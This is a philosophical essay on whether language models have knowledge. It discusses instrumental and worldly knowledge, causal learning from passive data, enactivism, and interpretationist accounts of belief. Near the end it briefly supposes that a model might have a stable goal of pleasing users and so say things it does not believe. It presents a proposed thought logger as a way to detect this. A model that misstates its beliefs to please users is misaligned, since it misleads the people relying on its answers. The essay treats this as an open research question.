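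A language model could also reach the right answer by comparing how plausible the two phrases are, as Yildirim and Paul suspect GPT-4 did in 2023. This should work well for common phrases and less well for rare ones, which would explain why GPT-4 did much worse with "sphere" and "cube".

However, GPT-4 might have had some model of the forces and failed to apply it when the words changed, much as people can know the layout of a maze and still miss the shortcut. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues more generally that a system's performance is limited evidence of its underlying competence. She thinks researchers can infer little from a network's successes and failures about whether it understands language as people do until they know what representations and procedures it uses.

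Yildirim and Paul's definition requires the subject to use a world model, not just have one. If a network represented forces in its activity but answered a question about them by comparing phrases, its correct answer would not express worldly knowledge.

### How predicting text might produce a world model

Yildirim and Paul suggest a reason why a network that only predicts text might come to represent forces. It depends on the close connection between prediction and compression. If the logarithm is to base 2, −log P is the number of bits needed to store a token using the network's predictions. A token to which the network gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one given a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a network to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text.

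One way to compress data is to find the process that generated it. Imagine a table of a million measurements of how far a stone has fallen after various times. We could store the formula d = 4.9t², where d is the distance in metres and t the time in seconds, along with the small errors in the measurements. This takes much less space than storing every row, and the formula also predicts distances at times nobody measured.

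Yildirim and Paul speculate that something similar could happen with text. People write about falling stones and spilled drinks because they have seen them. A network's weights are too small to hold all the text it trains on, so it might do better by recovering some of the processes people were writing about.

But any text is shaped by the grammar of its language and the conventions for asking and answering questions, as well as by the world it describes. A network could compress text well by capturing the grammar and the conventions while replacing physics with many rules of thumb. Yildirim and Paul acknowledge that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models recover causal models of the world. They find some support in experiments where researchers trained small networks on the moves of a board game and could read the position on the board from the networks' activity.

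### Why a language model might recover only part of one

Even if text contains enough information to recover a world model, that model may not be worth the computation it requires. A rough simulation is enough to predict whether spilled water will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a much more detailed one. People and machines have limited resources, so they do better to use detailed models only when the task requires them. Cognitive scientists call explanations of thought that account for these limits "resource-rational".

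Yildirim and Paul's human example comes from a 2022 study of mazes by Mark Ho and colleagues. To plan a route, a person doesn't have to keep every wall in mind. Ho and colleagues' model chooses a simplified version of the maze by weighing how good a plan it allows against how complex it is:

value of a simplified maze = expected value of the plan − cost of keeping the maze in mind.

In an invented example, a maze has eight walls, but only two affect the best route. A plan earns 20 points if it follows the best route and 10 if it runs into a wall and needs a detour. Each wall kept in mind subtracts 1 point.

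| Walls kept in mind | Value of the plan | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| The two that matter | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The best choice is to represent the two walls and ignore the other six. The result is an incomplete but still structure-preserving model of the maze.

Representing part of the world helps a language model predict its training text, but it takes up some of the model's weights and computation. If writers often mention that water runs downhill but rarely describe the exact path of a spill, training would favour a rough model of water. Yildirim and Paul suggest that most instrumental knowledge includes only this limited kind of worldly knowledge. The trade-off happens implicitly during training, so developers can't easily control it or see what a network has left out.

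The comparison with the maze is imperfect, because a person who has ignored a wall can look again when she needs to. A language model can't recover from its weights what they never captured. But it may be able to use separate software that simulates physics, and Yildirim and Paul recommend combining language models with explicit world models. The whole system would then use a world model, even if the language model alone did not.

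### Language and thought

Yildirim and Paul's proposal competes with a less generous view of what language models learn. In 2023, Mahowald and colleagues argued that language models had largely acquired formal linguistic competence but not functional linguistic competence. The first is command of the language itself, and the second is what people need to use language in the world, including reasoning, knowing facts and understanding social situations.

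Part of their case comes from neuroscience. The areas of the human brain that process language are largely separate from those that people use for arithmetic, logic or thinking about what others believe. Some people who lose almost all their language after brain damage can still do sums and play chess. This shows that people can think without much language, which makes it more plausible that a machine could have language without much thought. But a network trained on text might still acquire both, and it might use the same weights for tasks that the brain divides among different areas.

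Yildirim and Paul observed in 2023 that GPT-4 gave compelling answers to some of the examples Mahowald and colleagues had used. Since then, some of the abilities that make up functional competence have improved more than others. Claude Fable 5.2's score on *AA-Omniscience* shows that the best models of 2026 recall a great many facts, but a system can recall a fact without using a world model.

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on concepts that people use in modelling the world, such as helping, deceiving, left and right. It has 4,374 items in 11 domains, and its designers can vary the objects, people and places in each item to make it harder to answer from word statistics alone. All 20 models tested did worse than people. They did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations, which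 are the subjects of intuitive physics and cognitive maps. However, all 20 were open-weight models, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. They were not the strongest models of 2025, and their scores are weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

Good results on social questions may not show that a language model has a model of other minds, either. Most tests in this area require it to predict what a character in a story will think or do. *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* (2026) describes an interactive task in which the persuader has to get someone to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which information to reveal. To do this well, the persuader has to be sensitive to what that person already knows and cares about. The study concludes that language models can persuade people without planning in this way. Persuasion is therefore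 another ability that a system might have without the world model that people would use for it.

### Sensory contact and testimony

In her January 2026 paper, Paul uses "worldly" more broadly, to include knowledge that comes from sensory contact with the world. Even a worm can have worldly knowledge of its surroundings in this sense, but not under the 2024 definition, because it has no world model. Conversely, a network that recovered a causal model of falling objects from text alone could meet the 2024 definition but not the 2026 one, because it would never have had sensory contact with anything.

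The wider sense is hard to apply to knowledge from testimony, which people get from what others say and write. A woman in Leeds reads in a guidebook that the garden Koraku-en is in Okayama. She now knows this, but she has never seen the garden. If worldly knowledge required sensory contact with the garden, she wouldn't have it, and neither would anyone who knows about ancient Rome. Perhaps indirect contact is enough, through the guidebook's writer, who visited the garden. But then a similar chain connects the garden to a language model trained on the guidebook.

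A defender of the contact requirement could reply that the woman understands the guidebook because she has seen other gardens and cities. I think this is the best reply, but it changes the role of contact. Her experience now matters because it helps her grasp what the sentence is about, which is what a world model does on the 2024 definition. If a network could acquire a good enough world model another way, the reply would give no further reason to require contact.

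In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that text can't supply this understanding. Two people on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns to predict their replies. Bender and Koller argue that however well the octopus predicts, it will never grasp what the words mean.

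Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, reply that knowledge doesn't require direct contact with its subject. They rely on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that anything we know can be evidence for something else, even if we only inferred it. Johannes Kepler inferred from Tycho Brahe's observations that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton inferred a law of gravity from Kepler's laws, which nobody had observed directly. Bird also points out that he remembers the melting point of lead but not the experience of learning it. Gomes and Shyam ask how the octopus's access to the land differs in kind from our access to viruses and quarks, which we know about only through instruments and theory. If the islanders described their world in enough detail, the octopus might come to know about it.

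This is a good argument against requiring direct contact with every subject of knowledge, but it doesn't show that a system could start with no contact at all. Physicists who study quarks can see their instruments, and the octopus has seen rocks, water and other animals. A network trained only on text has less to start from than either. Pavlick nevertheless makes a case that such a network can capture the essential parts of linguistic meaning, though she treats the question as open.

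Gomes and Shyam also argue that AI systems must have knowledge because people have used their output as evidence, for example about how proteins fold. This is less convincing, because people also use a thermometer's readings as evidence. Their argument is limited to knowledge that people can state in sentences, and they accept that a language model doesn't know how to ride a bicycle.

Many models now learn from images as well as text, which makes it harder to say that they have no contact with the world. Gallistel holds that a symbol can refer to something only if the two are causally connected, and he accepts that a machine can have this connection. When a computer controls a chemical bath, for example, a sensor turns the temperature into a signal, which the computer stores as a pattern of bits. A camera connects a photograph to a scene in a similar way. If sensors are enough for sensory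 contact, a model that receives photographs may meet Paul's wider requirement.

A network trained on photographs and text could still lack worldly knowledge in the 2024 sense. It might learn which words go with which photographs by matching patterns, just as it might learn which phrases go together in text. A photograph of a box balanced on a ball doesn't show what will happen when someone nudges it.

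## The view that language models are tools and know nothing

A toddler who has knocked down plenty of towers knows roughly what a nudge will do to a box balanced on a ball. Goddu and colleagues hold that a network could not learn this from any amount of text, because predicting what comes next does not teach what it is to make something happen. All three work in philosophy departments, and Goddu has also studied how children learn about causes. Their two-page letter contains several arguments, and some rule out more knowledge than others. A language model might still know the capital of Germany if prediction can't teach causation, but not if language models are tools and tools know nothing.

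### Maps, abacuses and guide dogs

Goddu and colleagues compare a language model to a map or an abacus because they think it is not the kind of thing that could be knowledgeable or ignorant. On this view, a chatbot seems to be someone because engineers designed it to seem so. Making a model more accurate does not turn it into the thing it models, so even a very good model of how knowledgeable people write is not a knowledgeable person.

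One reply is that a language model can answer questions nobody has asked before. But a map can also yield facts its maker didn't know. A surveyor may plot two hundred villages without noticing that two of them are equally far from the castle. If a walker later discovers this by measuring the map with a ruler, nobody concludes that the map knew it. The example is still a problem for the claim that the maker and the user have the knowledge instead, since neither knows this fact until the walker measures the distances.

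A bigger difference is how little the user of a language model has to do. Someone using an abacus chooses the sum, moves the beads by rules she has learned and reads off the result. *The calculator analogy*, an article about students' use of language models, points out that a calculator takes over only the middle stage of solving a problem. A language model can also suggest what to work out and present what looks like a finished answer. A person who can't add can't do much with an abacus, but someone who speaks no Japanese can have a letter translated into it. The skill in the translation comes from the many people who wrote the Japanese text in the training data, none of whom has seen the letter. It doesn't come from the user, and the model's engineers may not speak Japanese either.

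So some competence here belongs to no particular user or maker. This doesn't show that it is knowledge, but a tool can know things. A blind man uses a guide dog to get home, and the dog knows the way, although people bred and trained it for their own purposes. An interpreter at a summit is an instrument of two governments and knows both languages. If the map knows nothing, it must be because it lacks something that the dog and the interpreter have.

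The claim that models never become what they model also needs support. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a program that simulates a person doing long division does divide numbers. The two sides disagree about whether knowing is more like raining or more like dividing, and a general claim about models can't settle that.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to critics who call language models "just" next-token predictors without specifying which capacity the models lack. This objection doesn't apply to Goddu and colleagues, who say the models lack agency and a grasp of causation.

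### Whose task is it?

The guide dog has goals of its own, such as getting to its food bowl, but according to Goddu and colleagues, a language model has none. When a chatbot summarises a contract, the goal belongs to the person who needs the summary. They add that the model's answers are true and relevant only "by our lights", and that it would be more accurate to say that language models don't do anything at all.

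Relevance does depend on what the person asking wants, but the sentence is true whatever anyone wants, because Koraku-en is in Okayama. A defender of the letter could reply that the string "Okayama" refers to a city only because readers take it to, so the model's output by itself is neither true nor false. This claim about where words get their meaning needs an argument like Bender and Koller's octopus, and it faces the same difficulties as that argument.

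It is also unclear why a knower must be performing a task of its own. Paul's definition of instrumental knowledge requires a well-defined task, but does not require that the task be the knower's own. An accountant who hates her job knows the tax code, even though she performs only her employer's tasks. Goddu and colleagues could answer that she does them to earn a living, which is her own aim. They would then be requiring that a knower have some aims of its own, even if the task serves someone else's.

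Agents built from language models may seem to meet this weaker requirement, because they pursue intermediate goals that the user never mentioned. An agent asked to repair a program, for example, may first try to find the right file or reproduce the fault. But a defender of the letter can fairly say that these goals are still the user's, since the agent derives them from her request in much the same way that a satnav works out intermediate turns from the destination a driver typed in.

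### What a rat learns from a lever

Psychologists used the word "instrumental" long before Yildirim and Paul did. In Pavlovian conditioning, a tone sounds before each delivery of food, whatever the rat does, and the rat learns to expect food when it hears the tone. In instrumental conditioning, food arrives when the rat presses a lever, and the rat can learn that pressing brings food. The letter cites the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's work on instrumental conditioning. Goddu and colleagues complain that Yildirim and Paul have the term backwards, because predicting the next token resembles learning that food follows the tone, not learning that pressing the lever brings food.

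Experimenters have ways of checking that a rat has learned what its action does. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two of them. In contingency degradation, they begin to give the rat the same food when it has not pressed the lever. One common measure of how much difference the action makes is

contingency = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose a pellet arrives in 10% of the seconds in which the rat presses and never otherwise, so the contingency is 0.1. If the experimenters then add free pellets in 10% of the other seconds, the contingency falls to zero. Rats then press less, even though food follows a press as often as before. A rat that had learned only how often food follows a press would have no reason to change.

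The other test is devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water. Experimenters then let the rat have its fill of one reward and see whether it gives up the action that used to produce that reward. Rats do so after moderate training, but *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that after extensive training they keep pressing out of habit for food they no longer want. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* explains that psychologists therefore reserve the term "goal-directed action" for behaviour that combines knowledge of what an action will cause with the value of that outcome.

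Yildirim and Paul's published reply to the letter is mainly about terminology. They use "instrumental" in their own sense and are not claiming that language models learn as Dickinson's rats do, a point Paul repeats in her January 2026 paper. This answers the complaint about the word, though a psychologist could easily misread them. It doesn't answer the complaint about causation, because Yildirim and Paul also suggested that language models may recover some of the world's causal structure.

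A defender of language models could instead say that much knowledge has nothing to do with causes. "Koraku-en is in Okayama" is not about making or changing anything, and a child can know it without knowing how gardens come to be where they are. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives some, but not conclusive, reason to attribute knowledge and belief to language models, if we understand these states in undemanding terms. If that is right, the argument about causation can show only that language models lack a certain kind of knowledge. To show that they know nothing, Goddu and colleagues would have to rely on their claim that a knower must be an agent.

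### Seeing and doing

The letter's example is a repeating sequence of coloured lights on a wall: green, yellow, red. Anyone watching can soon predict the next colour without learning that the light comes from a traffic signal outside, or that the colours would vanish if someone switched the signal off. A longer record of the sequence wouldn't help, since a hidden projector could produce the same one.

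In this case the record leaves out the cause. A record can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose a gardener has 200 rose bushes, half in poor soil and half in good soil, and gives plant food mostly to the bushes that seem to need it.

| Soil | Fed bushes that bloomed | Unfed bushes that bloomed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Good | 18 of 20 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
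| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Feeding raises the chance of blooming by 20 percentage points in either soil. Yet fed bushes bloomed less often overall, because most of them were in poor soil. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A visitor who knew only which bushes the gardener had fed should bet on the unfed ones to bloom, and she would win more often than not. If she then stopped feeding her own roses, she would get fewer flowers.

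The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(x) for an intervention that sets x, to distinguish it from merely observing x. With x for feeding, y for blooming and z for the soil,

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z).

The first formula weights the two soils by how common they are among fed bushes, and gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.50. The second weights them by how common they are in the whole garden, because feeding every bush would not change its soil, and gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. For unfed bushes, the corresponding figures are 0.60 and 0.45. In the observed data, feeding appears to lower the figure by ten points, when it actually raises it by twenty. Someone who had recorded the soil could calculate the right answer from observations alone, but she would already need to know that soil affects both the feeding and the flowers.

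Pearl argues that systems that learn only from statistics can't get from the first kind of probability to the second. Goddu and colleagues make the stronger claim that prediction can't give a system even the notion of making something happen.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Both arguments apply clearly to a system that sees only lights, or only the totals for the roses. But people also write about what happened when they changed something. If the gardener notes in her diary that she fed a randomly chosen half of the bushes and that this half did better, the diary records an intervention that any reader can learn from. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this point about internet text in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They observe that learning passively from data isn't the same as learning from purely observational data.

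They tested what a passive learner could pick up. In their simplest task, five variables, A to E, affected one another in ways that changed between episodes. An expert program set each variable in turn to see its effects, then chose the action that would most increase a target variable. A network learned to imitate the expert's recorded actions and never acted during training. D had no influence on E in any of the training episodes.

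Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in new systems in which D was the main influence on E. It ran its own experiments, found the link and used it, with results close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler strategies, such as relying on correlations or repeating whichever action had given the highest value. The network had learned from its training data how to find causal links. It could not have been reciting this one, because the data did not include it.

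They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a text game, the player earned a reward for choosing an object that was unique in colour, shape or texture, and had to discover which feature mattered by altering objects and seeing what was rewarded. The prompt contained four complete sample games, in which the right feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could still succeed when the third feature was right, but only if the sample games included explanations or reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues had picked samples that worked well for the two familiar features, so the result shows only what the model could do with favourable help.

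These systems are small and tidy, and Lampinen and colleagues expect learners that act during training to do better. Still, their results are strong evidence against the claim that a passive learner can't acquire a general method for finding causes. The results are compatible with Pearl's mathematics, since the network had to intervene when it was tested.

Correlations can still easily mislead such a learner. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small networks on artificial worlds built like the rose garden, in which the correlation between two variables was negative but the true effect was positive. The networks had to predict what would happen if someone set the first variable, given four records from that world. When all four records came from observation, the network got the direction of the effect backwards in 29 of 50 worlds and right in 7. When all four came from interventions,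 a network trained in the same way got it right in 41 and backwards in 4, about as many reversals as chance variation in the records would produce.

Given a mixture of the two, the network got the causal direction right in 18 worlds and reversed it in 19. Xun then removed the observational records from its input without retraining it, and it gave the right direction in 7 of 9 worlds. It could already use the interventions but had been following the correlation. Most of the networks had about 25 million parameters, and the pattern persisted in one with 930 million. All are tiny beside current language models, so their error rate is weak evidence about those models. But the networks given only interventions did learn causal direction from passive training, which is hard to reconcile with the letter.

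Goddu and colleagues might say that the causal understanding in these cases belongs to the experts and writers who produced the data. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), which trains a language model to choose interventions, gives an explanation they could accept. On this account, a language model has absorbed how scientists write about causes rather than learned about causes by experimenting, and that writing reflects real causes because the scientists understand them.

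But people also learn about causes from testimony, as the woman in Leeds learned where Koraku-en is. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues that a trusted teacher's description can be as useful as a demonstration or direct experience.

### Children, adults and a strange machine

A defender of the letter could reply, as with the guidebook, that a pupil must already have the idea of a cause to understand what her teacher says. Goddu and colleagues hold that people develop this idea from experience of their own and others' goal-directed actions. They rely on a review by Goddu and Gopnik (2024), *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, which compares children with other animals. Many animals learn to control their movements and act effectively. A smaller number, including human children, also learn to change their surroundings in targeted ways. Only humans build abstract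 theories and imagine how the past might have gone differently.

This makes it plausible that human causal understanding starts from action, but it doesn't show that action is the only route to that understanding. Similarly, children learn to talk before they read, but that doesn't show that nobody could learn a language from writing. Goddu and Gopnik also report that other animals mostly learn about the effects of their own actions, whereas people learn from what others do and from events that nobody caused. The distinctively human part of causal learning therefore seems to depend least on acting for oneself.

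Acting does help. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 306 adults tried to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. In the harder version, the machine needed all the right objects at once. Of the people who chose their own tests, 69% identified these objects exactly, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests and saw the same results. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% of them succeeded.

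So planning a test is little use to someone who doesn't see the result. The last group may also have done badly because they had to keep their own plans separate from another person's results. And every participant had been acting in the world for at least 22 years, so the experiment can't show whether anyone could acquire the idea of a cause without acting. It does show that people who merely watch can often find a cause, though less often than people who choose their own tests.

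Samiei and colleagues gave the same problem to six language models, which also chose their own tests. GPT-5 found both the right objects and the right rule in 22 of 24 attempts at the harder version, compared with 34 of 51 people. DeepSeek's chat model did so in 1 of 24 attempts. The best people needed fewer tests than GPT-5. But GPT-5 changed which objects were on an unfamiliar machine, observed the effect, and worked out what would switch the machine on, rather than predicting the next light in a fixed sequence.

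### Agents that learn from results

In 2023, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* could fairly say that nothing in the training of language models was designed for causal inference. Developers now routinely train agents with verifiable rewards, such as a reward for repairing a program so that it runs. The result of the model's own action then changes the model, which looks much more like learning from the lever than from the tone.

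Whether it meets the psychologists' definition depends on which definition they use. It plainly fits instrumental learning in the broad sense of behaviour changing because of its consequences. Goal-directed action requires more. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, if the model takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the algorithm changes the weights w by an amount

Δw ∝ R × ∇ log P(a | s),

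where ∇ log P(a | s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. Large rewards therefore strengthen the actions that preceded them. Nothing in this rule requires the model to represent what the action brought about. The reward might leave only a tendency to do a in situations like s, which is how psychologists describe the overtrained rat's habit.

The rule doesn't prevent a model from representing consequences either, and doing so might well earn it more reward. To find out whether an agent does this, researchers could give it a version of the devaluation test. Suppose the agent runs two unfamiliar programs with meaningless names and discovers that the first produces a chart and the second a table. The user then says that she no longer needs charts, without mentioning either program. An agent acting from habit would keep running both, while one that connects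 the action with its result, and the result with what the user wants, would drop the first program without further training. The names must be meaningless so that the agent can't rely on what people have written about similar programs.

GPT-5's success with the strange machine suggests that some models would do well on the causal half of this test. It had to track which of its actions produced which results, and it did so without any change to its weights. The claim that language models can't appreciate the connection between their actions and outcomes poorly describes the better agents of 2026, though it was reasonable when critics had in mind a network that only continued text.

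### Needs, stakes and life

A defender of the letter can accept all this and still object that the agent has no use for a chart. The rat wants the pellet because it is hungry, and it would die without food. But an agent loses nothing when its repair fails, even though the user is left with a broken program.

This objection draws on enactivism, which Thompson helped to develop in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), written with Francisco Varela and Eleanor Rosch. Enactivists hold that a living thing has to keep producing and repairing its own body with materials from outside, so some of what it meets is good or bad for it. Sugar, for example, is food only for an organism that can live on it, and a bacterium that swims towards sugar is already making sense of its surroundings in a very simple way. Enactivists see human knowledge as a far more elaborate form of the same activity, and they reject the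 idea that a mind first builds a picture of an independent world and then decides what to do about it. Noë has argued along related lines that perceiving is something we do with our bodies, by moving and exploring, rather than something that happens to us.

If knowing is an activity of living things, a language model can't know anything, and better predictions or more reliable answers won't change that. Rewards won't change it either, because developers choose them and they stop when training ends. A model with fixed weights can give a thousand wrong answers in a row and be no worse off. The rat differs because it continues to have its needs, even though evolution gave it those needs and it didn't choose them.

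Enactivism also offers a reason why this should matter to knowledge. When a thermostat's metal strip bends too far, we call it an error only because somebody wanted the room warmer. A rat that goes to the wrong place for food is mistaken by a standard that comes from its own life. On this account, a system without needs has no standard of its own by which its states could be mistaken, so it can't have beliefs and therefore can't have knowledge.

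However, a belief can be false without harming the person who holds it. A woman who thinks that the garden Koraku-en is in Kyoto is mistaken even if nothing in her life depends on where it is. Some false beliefs even help the people who hold them, such as a patient's excessive confidence that she will recover. It is hard to count these beliefs as errors by a standard based on staying alive. Enactivists can reply that people acquire stricter standards by living among others who correct them, but then they have to explain why a model corrected by users and automatic checks could not acquire such standards too.

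Research on rats also makes it difficult to argue that knowing something requires having a stake in it. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned that one action produced food pellets and another a sugar solution. Experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats worked harder for the sugar solution only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty, and so had learned what it was worth to them in that state.

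Drinking the solution away from the levers changed how much the rats wanted it, but taught them nothing new about which action produced it, which they had already learned. An enactivist can take this as evidence that outcomes get their value through a body's experience, which no language model has. Dickinson's account of goal-directed action treats knowledge of an outcome as separate from the outcome's value. A model without needs would not value outcomes, and perhaps could not act for reasons of its own. To conclude that it also lacks knowledge of outcomes, a defender of the letter has to hold that only a being with something at stake can know what its actions do, and the experiments on rats don't establish that.

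## Reading knowledge from behaviour, and the view of models as libraries

Goddu and colleagues start from what kind of thing a knower must be, and conclude that a language model is not that kind of thing. Interpretationists instead hold that if treating a system as having certain beliefs and goals explains its behaviour well, it really has them, whatever it is made of.

Dennett often used the example of a chess computer. An opponent would take far too long to predict its next move from its program or the currents in its circuits, so she does better to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and can see that her queen is unprotected. Dennett called this adopting the intentional stance. He thought that anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict this way has beliefs, even a thermostat, though its beliefs would be few and simple.

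Davidson began with someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. She can't tell what his words mean until she has some idea what he believes, and she can't tell what he believes until she understands his words. To start, she assumes that he is mostly right about his surroundings and notices which words he uses when it rains or a dog runs past. Davidson therefore demands more evidence than Dennett does. In 1990 he argued that typed conversation alone can't show that a machine means anything, because the person at the keyboard can't see how the machine's words relate to things in the world. So an interpretationist may refuse to credit a chatbot with knowledge, however well it converses.

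### Beliefs come with goals

Suppose a guest asks the hotel's chatbot for the garden, which is behind the house, and it sends her to the front. It may want to help her but falsely believe the garden is there, or it may have a true belief about where the garden is and want to keep her out. Her evidence fits both explanations. Interpretationists therefore attribute beliefs and desires together, so that they make sense of many actions at once.

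This is why Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at how language models act as well as at whether they represent the world. Between them, rival theories of representation require an inner state to carry information about the thing it represents, affect what the system does, figure in recognisable reasoning, share the thing's structure, and exist because some process selected it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the part of natural selection, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. They find good evidence, much of it from inside trained models, that language models meet all these conditions. They accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to a lesser degree.

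Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. Some of their evidence comes from economic games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played as the one receiving offers. They also point to coding agents, which divide a job into steps, write a plan, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass.

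An agent gets its goals from a user's prompt and often starts each session with no memory of the last, but neither fact seems a good reason to deny it knowledge. A man who can't form new memories after an accident still knows the capital of Germany, and some agents now keep notes between sessions.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially a more serious threat. Small changes in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its actions as steps towards one goal. For example, GPT-4 gave one answer about a ball and a box but usually gave the opposite answer about a sphere and a cube, and it was unclear which belief would explain both.

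They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent, with its own beliefs and desires, or that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers change because it doesn't always say what it believes. Both replies create a problem for anyone who wants to read knowledge from answers. If each conversation is a separate agent, "GPT-4 knows that p" is at best shorthand for a claim about many short-lived agents. If the model's main goal is to please, its answers are poor evidence of its beliefs. GPT-4 also had no obvious reason to think that a wrong answer about cubes would please a user more than a wrong answer about boxes.

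Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence about whether models have beliefs and desires is inconclusive. Representationalists hold that a belief requires an inner state that represents a proposition and has the right effects. Goldstein and Levinstein expect faster progress on this view because researchers can inspect everything inside a network, but not inside a person.

### Starting from what chatbots plainly do

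Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are more confident. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understood a question about Germany and answered it, rather than from a theory of belief that they then test ChatGPT against. They then assume that answering a question requires understanding it, that understanding it requires beliefs, and that answering it on purpose requires goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions.

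A critic may object that the observation is only loose talk, like a driver's remark that the satnav thinks they are on another road. Cappelen and Dever answer that people who speak loosely usually take back what they said when pressed. Someone who says it is three o'clock will admit, if asked, that it is really two minutes past. People who say ChatGPT understood their question don't usually withdraw the remark.

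They also warn against concluding from bad performance that there is no mind. A small child may answer a question with nonsense, or cry because of something an imaginary friend said, and nobody concludes that she has no beliefs. This is a fair reply to people who dismiss models because of a few absurd mistakes. It helps less with the sphere and the cube, where the problem is identifying which belief the model has.

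The argument is weakest where it moves from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions to the claim that it has mental states. A ticket machine asks where a passenger wants to go and responds to her answer, but it doesn't follow that the machine is curious. If answering a question only means producing a suitable reply, ChatGPT does it, but so would a program that looked up replies in a very long list. If answering requires understanding and intention, a sceptic will say that nobody has observed ChatGPT answering anything. Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT answers questions and so has whatever answering requires, but the sceptic can use the same connection to argue that ChatGPT lacks intentions and so can't really be answering.

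### Is interpretationism too coarse?

Paul objects that interpretationism ignores the states and processes that produce a system's behaviour. If two systems behave alike, the same beliefs explain both equally well. An interpretationist must then say that the hotel's two chatbots know the same things, even though one looks up its replies in a list and the other uses a plan. She would also have to treat a visitor who remembers Koraku-en the same as a model that has only read about it, if their answers were alike. DeVita makes a related complaint in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems.

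An interpretationist can reply that differences inside a system usually show up somewhere in its behaviour. When the dining room is closed, the chatbot with the plan can suggest the kitchen, and the one with the list can't unless somebody wrote that answer down. If no possible question could distinguish the two chatbots, she may deny that they differ in what they know. In practice, though, an interpreter has seen only a small sample of behaviour, and information about the mechanism would help her predict the rest.

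Much the same objection applies to Paul's own account. Yildirim and Paul's preprint defines instrumental knowledge by abilities, so on that definition two systems with the same abilities have the same instrumental knowledge. Paul later requires an internal state that guides what the system does, but this restricts the system's inner workings only slightly, since an entry in a list can guide a reply just as a plan can. So both chatbots may have instrumental knowledge of where the garden is.

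The requirement makes a difference in some cases. Suppose the software breaks down one evening, and a receptionist secretly types the chatbot's replies. The guests notice nothing. Paul can say that the software has no instrumental beliefs that evening, because none of its states guides the answers. An interpretationist will agree once she learns about the receptionist, but she has to look beyond the replies to find out which system to interpret. Paul's reliability condition may also require examining the mechanism, if Lyons is right that the algorithm determines which other answers count.

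Paul distinguishes the list from the plan mainly because she has a second category, worldly knowledge. Instrumental knowledge alone is nearly as coarse as the knowledge that interpretationists attribute. That isn't a serious fault if the concept is meant to identify which systems can be relied on for answers, but it weakens her objection. An interpretationist could also use "knows" for the broad pattern of behaviour and leave the underlying differences to cognitive science.

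### Logging a system's thoughts

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more direct way to take mechanisms into account. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he asks researchers to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. Finding the concepts a model represents isn't enough for this. Researchers might find that a network represents both Koraku-en and Okayama while it answers a question, but that wouldn't show whether the network takes the garden to be in Okayama, is considering the possibility, or is writing a story in which somebody says so.

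Chalmers's main challenge is to build a thought logger. It would take a full description of the system's algorithm and current state, along with facts about its surroundings if they matter, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. When a user asks about the Koraku-en garden, the log might record that the model believes the garden is in Okayama and has the goal of answering her. Chalmers would like to extend the log to include the system's reasons for each attitude, which would help ordinary readers, and the mechanism responsible for it, which would help scientists. He is open to including attitudes that people don't have.

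With a good thought logger, researchers could tell the hotel's list from its plan without waiting for the dining room to close. They could also check whether a model sometimes believes one thing and says another to please the user. Nobody has anything like this for people, whose thoughts psychologists infer mostly from behaviour.

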